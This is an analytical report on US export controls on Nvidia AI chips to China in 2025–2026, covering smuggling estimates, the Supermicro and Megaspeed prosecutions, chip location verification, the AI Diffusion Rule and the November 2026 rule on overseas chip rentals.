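Huang argues that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market. In remarks prepared for House investigators on 1 December, he said that Huawei could use that market to grow and to spread its technology and standards. He compared the danger to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a world leader. He had told investors in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and that export restrictions had strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

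The argument depends heavily on software. AI developers write their programs with tools made for Nvidia's chips, and switching to Huawei's chips takes months of engineering. Each large customer that switches also finds faults for Huawei to fix, which makes switching easier for the next. Some of this work has begun, as DeepSeek has already tested its V4 communication code on both companies' chips. If Chinese companies could buy enough Nvidia chips, they would have less reason to continue switching.

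Huang also told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The January rule fits that principle because it keeps Blackwell out of China and limits H200 exports to half of American sales. Supporters can say that the United States keeps its lead while its companies earn money that would otherwise go to Huawei.

The comparison with 5G is weaker than it sounds. Huawei built its position in 5G while TSMC was making its chips, and it could supply every customer it won. By contrast, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has limited how many AI chips it can make. As long as Huawei can sell all of them, an H200 sold to ByteDance adds to China's supply of AI chips without taking business from Huawei.

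### The case against selling

Critics argue that selling the chips would help Chinese AI immediately, and they doubt that it would hurt Chinese chipmakers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment. Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chair, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of putting profit before national security. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes both senators' statements. Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, since Nvidia would earn revenue from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

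The critics' best evidence is the amount of compute involved. A company with 100,000 H200s could complete a training run of about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. That is around 36 times the estimate for V4 Pro and about 70% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If all ten or so approved buyers had received that many chips, China would have gained about a million H100e, or 5% of the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025. DeepSeek has said that a shortage of compute held back its models, and a delivery of that size would have relieved much of that shortage.

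Critics also doubt that sales would change China's 2014 plan to build a complete chip industry. Chinese buyers have good reason to support the plan, since any company that had rebuilt its business around the H20 in early 2025 would have lost its supply that April. Washington can use China's dependence as leverage only by threatening to cut off the supply, and each threat encourages China to become less dependent.

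### What Beijing's refusal implies

The refusal weakens the case for selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American hardware. Chinese companies wanted the chips and had American permission to buy them, but their government blocked most of the purchases. Georgetown University's Jacob Feldgoise, quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing cares more about finding customers for Chinese chipmakers than about getting Nvidia's better hardware. If so, the United States cannot make China dependent by offering more chips, because Beijing decides how many to accept.

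But Beijing's reasoning also supports part of Huang's argument. Chinese officials would have little reason to block H200s unless they believed, as Huang does, that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. They may be thinking more about the next few years than about 2026. Huawei's output is small now, but the company will need loyal customers and mature software when Chinese memory makers can supply more HBM.

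China's refusal of the H200 supports the critics' claim that it will build its own industry whatever the United States sells. But they also have to explain why a country so short of compute would refuse chips this good. One possible answer is that Chinese developers needed the H200 less urgently because they could get Blackwell chips from smugglers or rent them abroad. Beijing may also have been holding out for permission to buy Blackwell chips. Or it may have accepted slower progress in AI for a few years to build a stronger chip industry.

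The deliveries from August to October look more like rationing than a complete refusal. Beijing let in some chips for two of its largest technology companies but reportedly kept most of their allowance off the mainland, which left much of the home market to Chinese suppliers. Under that policy, China gets some of the computing power that worries the critics, while Nvidia gets too few customers to keep China dependent on its technology. The United States could stop the chip sales by refusing licences, but it cannot create the dependence Huang wants without Beijing's consent.

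## Smuggled chips and enforcement, 2023–2026

While Beijing was keeping H200s out in early 2026, Chinese companies could still buy restricted Nvidia chips from smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the AI compute sold worldwide by then, and seven or eight times the compute China later received in licensed H200s.

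Chip smuggling into China grew from almost nothing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed in October 2023 that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or at most a few thousand. Chinese companies had little need for smuggled chips while they could legally buy the H800. Gregory Allen said in written testimony to a House committee that industry sources had told him of large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. In mid-2024, participants in eight smuggling networks showed reporters evidence of deals worth more than $100 million per network. Demand rose again when the US government banned the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in the next three months.

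### Counting chips that left the legal supply chain

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from evidence of chips leaving legal channels abroad and once from evidence of dealers selling them in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed every alleged case from 2024 and 2025 that it could find in indictments and press investigations, except attempts known to have failed. The listed cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nine-tenths of the total.

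| Alleged case | H100e | Share that Epoch AI assumes reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Servers made by Supermicro | 141,000 | Between half and all |
| Chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres | 111,000 | Between none and all |
| Ten smaller cases | about 30,000 | Varies by case |

Epoch AI then multiplied by about 0.8, because some allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated, and divided by the share of smuggling that it thinks the authorities and the press have detected. A rough version of the calculation adds three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest, which makes about 191,000 H100e. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 153,000. If the authorities and the press have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000. Epoch AI's own model repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number, and its median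 for this estimate is 530,000.

The detection rate matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| Assumed share of smuggling detected | Total in the rough calculation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%. Its 90% range runs from 10% to 80% in the main text, although a note puts the top at 60%. Epoch AI based the median on other crimes, since researchers put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trade, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier shipments. Very large schemes may be especially easy to detect, in which case the two giant cases on the list could be a bigger share of all smuggling than 25%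 implies, and the total would be lower. But investigations can take a long time to become public, so there may be other large cases that are not yet public.

### Counting chips on sale in China

The second estimate is possible because Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so dealers advertise them and some talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips.

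Epoch AI estimated the size of the market by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give a market of 120,000 chips a year. Some companies arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Epoch AI guesses that dealers handle about 82% of the chips, which would raise the total to about 146,000. For 2025 it used a wider range for the number of dealers and allowed for much larger sales during the H20 ban, when one dealer reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth of chips.

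This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the simulated totals from both methods, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments support some of them. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both methods produce a long tail of very high totals and averaging them raises the median.

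Averaging also narrows the range, and the combined lower end of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the two methods made unrelated errors, but they rely on some of the same press reports and cases.

### Other estimates

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its evidence includes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds an estimate for 2025.

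| Period | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025 and total), H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The left-hand column does not add up because ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as an H100. Epoch AI converted them to 103,000 H100e because some were older, slower A100s. The estimates are closer in number of chips than in compute because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia Blackwells, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share.

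The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number for 2024, and Epoch AI built its resale method on CNAS's model. All the estimates also depend heavily on a few big cases. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro indictment.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of compute in Epoch AI's Supermicro figures, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the 660,000.

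The gap could have innocent causes. Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree, for example because one records where goods were made and the other where they went next, and some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. But the data do not depend on what journalists or prosecutors found, and they cover only one route. A true total well below 180,000 would therefore be hard to reconcile with the data unless most of the gap has an explanation other than smuggling.

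### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026, when the US Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that most of these servers went on to China.

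The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought. The indictment gives a firm amount for China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the purchases. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants used non-working replicas of the servers to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff and to try to deceive Commerce Department inspectors.

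In October Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial and denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang is still at large. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove that Liaw took part or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

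On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen whom they describe as a fugitive. They accuse Shao of using several companies to hide that server orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and quickly became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 of them, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips is the figure in Epoch AI's list. These chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI allows that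 none may have been smuggled.

The December indictment makes it more likely that smuggling took place. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao, Liaw and Chang diverted large quantities of servers to China, some of them on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. It does not charge Megaspeed, which has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

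The indictment also casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate, which counts some chips twice if any of Megaspeed's missing chips were in Supermicro's servers. In April Epoch AI treated the two companies as separate cases because press reports suggested that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and another server maker. Leaving Megaspeed out altogether would reduce the total from about 610,000 H100e to about 435,000.

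### The December 2026 hearings

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Quartz reports, and had argued that AI servers were too heavy to lose track of. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), contradicted him in testimony to Congress, saying of smuggling, "It's happening. It's a fact."

Huang changed position in December 2026. House committees questioned him in private for 11 hours on 1 December, partly about his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee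 in public: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told the senators he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He also defended his earlier statements about Megaspeed as his honest belief. He said he had not thought Alice Huang was a Chinese agent and that he had never given her confidential information.

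The defence rests on what Nvidia knew, but export law also covers what a seller had reason to know. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because, Huang explained, the company had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine certain boxes during inspections of its data centres. Similar warnings while Nvidia was still shipping would matter, but Huang's testimony did little to establish whether there were any. The House committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). He could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company.

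Nvidia also says that BIS never sent it an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for sales to Megaspeed, and that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Commerce Department investigators had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, a month before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. If BIS suspected Megaspeed but did not warn Nvidia, that would strengthen Nvidia's defence, and BIS would have to explain why.

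### Checking buyers and punishing sellers

BIS has a small budget for the size of the trade. Its total budget was $191 million a year in mid-2025, when the White House was asking Congress for $313 million. CNAS puts the enforcement budget at about $55 million and says it has fallen in real terms, even though BIS gained many new duties in 2022. The Supermicro purchases alone were worth about 45 times the enforcement budget. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit on three deals that the press uncovered.

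Checks on buyers depend mostly on sellers and foreign governments. Less than two weeks after bringing the main Supermicro case, US prosecutors brought another Supermicro-related case, accusing three people of trying to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That suggests a seller's checks can stop some orders. The alleged replicas in the main case suggest that these checks are much weaker after delivery, when the seller has to rely on what the buyer chooses to show.

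Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, under US pressure. In October 2026 its officials seized a shipment of servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade records. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has since asked the United States for the names of these companies because Malaysia lacks the customer records it needs to enforce its rules. Singapore has charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers.

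The law allows severe penalties, including up to 20 years in prison. For one reported $120 million order, a fine of twice the deal's value would be $240 million, more than BIS's annual budget, so CNAS argues that better enforcement would pay for itself. But to collect a fine, the government has to catch a violator who can pay it. Front companies can have few assets, and two of the four people charged in the main Supermicro case are out of the government's reach.

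CNAS also proposes rewards for informants, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial crime, which has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. This could work well for chips, because a large smuggling scheme needs many people to keep quiet. CNAS would also require sellers to notify BIS whenever controlled chips cross a border or change owners abroad, giving investigators a record to check against.

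Enforcement can hurt Chinese buyers even when it fails to stop a shipment. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same money buys half to two-thirds as much compute. ChinaTalk says Nvidia would not service smuggled chips, which could make large clusters harder to keep running.

### Chips that report their location

All of these checks are limited because a seller loses sight of a chip once it has been delivered. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on someone detecting diversion through third countries but do not provide a way to do it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is an attempt to provide one. As drafted, it would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through site inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves,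 according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A signal-based check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

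If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A chip in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia could reply in time. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fibre. A smuggler gains nothing by delaying the signal, because that can only make the chip look further away.

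Under this method, a slow network could make an honest customer's chip fail the check, so the trusted servers have to be fairly close to the data centres. Some operators keep their machines off the internet for security, and those chips could not reply. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could use another device to reply in its place. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. By that standard, a chip that stops replying is useful evidence if BIS has the staff to follow it up.

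The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had already deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, which makes it hard to argue that locating chips is infeasible. Meeting a legal requirement would still be harder than offering a voluntary product, because the system would have to work even when the chips' owners did not want it to.

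The commercial objection is stronger. Foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company or government, and worry that a tracking feature could later be used to shut the chips down. China's internet regulator raised that concern with Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that location checks need no shutdown switch, back door or hardware change. If the checks work through software alone, Nvidia could probably add them to many chips it has already sold, though owners of smuggled chips would have good reason to refuse the update.

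By 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was expected to pass the bill within days. Location checks could replace much of the guesswork in smuggling estimates with a count of chips that had stopped responding. They would not affect Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, because a chip in Malaysia would pass the check regardless of who was using it.

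## Chips in third countries and rented computing, 2025–2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent a restricted Nvidia chip in Malaysia or Japan without breaking US law, even though it needed a licence to buy one. To stop this, the United States had to regulate data centres in countries that are not its rivals. The Biden administration tried to do so in January 2025 with a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration never enforced that system and issued a narrower rule in November 2026.

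### Three groups of countries

The Biden administration released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a licence to send the most powerful data-centre chips anywhere in the world, and divided countries into three groups through exemptions and quotas.

| Group | Examples | Access to chips |
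|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners of the United States | Japan, Taiwan, Britain, Germany | No fixed limit for companies with headquarters in the group |
| Most other countries | Singapore, India, Poland, Israel, United Arab Emirates | A national allowance, with more for approved operators |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Presumption of denial |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the allowances in total processing performance (TPP), its score for chip speed. Each country in the middle group could import up to 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. An H100 scores 15,832, so the allowance came to about 49,900 H100s. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s, so the allowance was enough for only one such run at a time.

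There were three main ways to get chips without using up the national allowance:

- A buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without counting against it.
- A company could become an approved operator for a particular country and install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027.
- A company from the United States or a close partner could get one approval for many countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half at home.

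An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia. Approved operators also had to meet security standards, which were due to apply from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the control covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training took more than 10^26 operations. Someone who steals the weights gets the result of that computing without needing the chips. A cloud company could also break the rule by helping a foreign customer train such a model and take it abroad. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*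 (2025) advised providers to ask customers whether they meant to export the model. The control applied to almost no models at first, because Grok-3, probably the first model above the threshold, came out a month after the rule.

### Why allies and companies objected

BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from hostile users while allowing access to large clusters for countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). The quotas had a further purpose, which was to keep control over the use of very large clusters. A country that hosts such a cluster gains some of that control, and the quotas would have kept most of them in the United States and among its partners.

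The middle group contained many friendly countries, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members, although goods move freely between all 27. Two EU commissioners responded that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass". Microsoft, which could have qualified as an approved operator, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China if they could not count on American chips.

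Microsoft's warning was weak in the short run, because Huawei could not make enough AI chips for China, let alone for export. It was stronger over a decade, since a government planning its data centres has reason to avoid a supplier that limits how many chips it can buy. The quotas also did little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, which was one of the problems they were meant to solve. A Malaysian data centre, for example, could still rent out its share of the country's quota to a Chinese company.

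On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a replacement but gave few details.

### The Gulf agreements

President Trump, who was in the Gulf that week, announced agreements of the kind that would replace quotas. The United Arab Emirates and the United States planned a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies building there.

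If those 500,000 chips a year were Blackwells, each with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, they would amount to 1.25 million H100-equivalents (H100e) a year. G42's share would be 250,000 H100e a year. Over three years, that share would total more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have let one approved operator install in the country.

In return, the Emirates agreed to strengthen their safeguards against diversion and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and plans for several hundred thousand over five years.

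Licences were granted more slowly than the deals were announced. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's limit was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it was supposed to get. Microsoft also received licences for its own data centres in the Emirates.

Supporters argued that the agreements would tie rich countries with plenty of energy to American technology and keep Huawei out. Critics worried about putting so much compute in countries with close commercial ties to China. G42 had used Huawei equipment, which it agreed to remove before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. The Diffusion Rule would have applied one formula to every country in the middle group. The Gulf agreements instead let Washington ask for investment and security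 promises in return for each batch of chips, but other governments could not tell in advance what they would have to offer.

### Why Chinese companies could rent

In January 2009 BIS gave a formal opinion that selling computing power over a network is not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in a country subject to licensing needed permission to import its chips, but usually did not need permission for each Chinese customer.

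In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial use, such as a start-up training a chatbot.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta through the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat. The Financial Times reported the same year that Tencent had contracted for most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwells at a data centre in Osaka. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia.

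The three deals together involve about 53,000 chips, or 120,000–130,000 H100e. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled compute is about five times as high, but the comparison understates renting because it counts only deals that reporters found. On the other hand, some of the capacity may not have been running yet, and Tencent did not contract for every chip in Osaka.

Spending plans provide another rough check. Tencent originally planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips and computing in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). At an assumed rent of $2–3 per H100 an hour, that would pay for 170,000–260,000 H100s for a year. Tencent meant to buy some chips as well as rent, so this doesn't estimate how many it would have rented, but it suggests one company's demand could be larger than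 all three reported deals.

Even a modest amount of rented computing can matter. About 5,800 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do the estimated training computation for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 100 days. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that, after the model's release, BIS had begun mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas.

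### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

Since November 2023, a company with a Chinese parent had needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world. The retreat from the Diffusion Rule made some sellers doubt whether this requirement still applied.

The doubt arose because BIS had rearranged its regulations. The 2023 requirement was originally a separate control on particular users. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, which by then included that part of the 2023 requirement.

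Suppose Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore wanted to buy 1,000 H100s in July 2025. Exports to Singapore had not required a licence before the Diffusion Rule, so a seller could have concluded that the sale was now legal. An Alibaba subsidiary in the Emirates would clearly have needed a licence, because BIS had controlled shipments there since 2023.

BIS rejected that reading a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies predates the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the new requirements never covered it. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also describes the requirement for Chinese-owned companies as fully in force.

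BIS has the stronger argument on the wording, because it had promised not to enforce "new" requirements and this one was not new. Its reading is also consistent with the January 2026 rule that opened H200 sales to China, which kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies located outside China (BIS, 2026). That presumption would have been pointless if those companies needed no licence.

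Even so, Crowell & Moring (2026) describe uncertainty among exporters and advise companies to consider reporting possible past violations. The guidance also told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had. This suggests BIS thought some Chinese subsidiaries might have obtained chips during the year of doubt, though it did not estimate how many.

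The guidance covered only purchases, so a Chinese subsidiary that could not buy 1,000 H100s in Singapore could still rent them from another company there.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to restrict such rentals, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

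The main control applies to the supply of chips, not to renting itself. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP. It decides on applications case by case, with no presumption of denial.

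BIS expects suppliers and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. The control also covers indirect access, such as through a company that rents chips in bulk and sublets them.

Several details make the control harder to avoid:

- Morrison Foerster explain that compute counts across "linked data centers", sites joined by a network that share work and copy data as one system.
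- An operator that imports chips for local customers and later switches them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence at that point.
- Putting US-controlled chips inside a foreign-made server does not exempt them, however small their share of its value.

Operators that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

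BIS began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. Companies with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if BIS receives regular reports on the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

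The two requirements overlap, as some examples show.

| Who gets the chips | Where | Licence needed since 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian cloud company with only local customers | Malaysia | Yes, because of the country |
| American cloud company with only local customers | Malaysia | No, but BIS must receive reports |
| American cloud company renting 5,000 H100s to Alibaba | Malaysia | Yes, because of the customer |
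| Japanese cloud company renting 5,000 H100s to Alibaba | Japan | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese cloud company whose only Chinese customer rents 500 H100s | Japan | No |
| Alibaba's own subsidiary | Japan | Yes, as since 2023 |

The rule also repealed most of the *AI Diffusion Rule*, including its control on model weights. BIS kept the part that extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips going to "any location worldwide". Without that extension, BIS would have had more trouble controlling a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a supplier ships to Malaysia.

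### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold is low for training a large model:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. At about 36,000 TPP per chip, a rack has about 2.6 million TPP, so five racks would exceed the threshold but four would not. The GB300, a later Blackwell version that is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, has about 60,000 TPP per chip, so three racks would exceed the threshold. The reported deals were far larger. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta total about seven times the threshold, and the Osaka data centre's total is about 45 times the threshold.

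At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The table shows how long they would take to train some of the models discussed earlier, based on the same estimates of training compute.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About four months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | About a year |
| Kimi K3 | 2 × 10^25 | About two years |
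| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | About ten years |

A Chinese developer could therefore still train a late-2024 model like V3 without the data centre needing a licence under this control, but not a model close to the 2026 frontier. More efficient methods would shorten training times. But leading developers' training runs have grown faster than efficiency alone can offset, so a fixed threshold will cover a smaller share of the computing power a competitive model needs.

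The threshold is less restrictive for running a finished model. About 750 H100s have enough memory to store around 40 copies of Kimi K3. A company that stored fewer copies could use the chips to serve many customers or generate training data.

### Early effects on contracts and budgets

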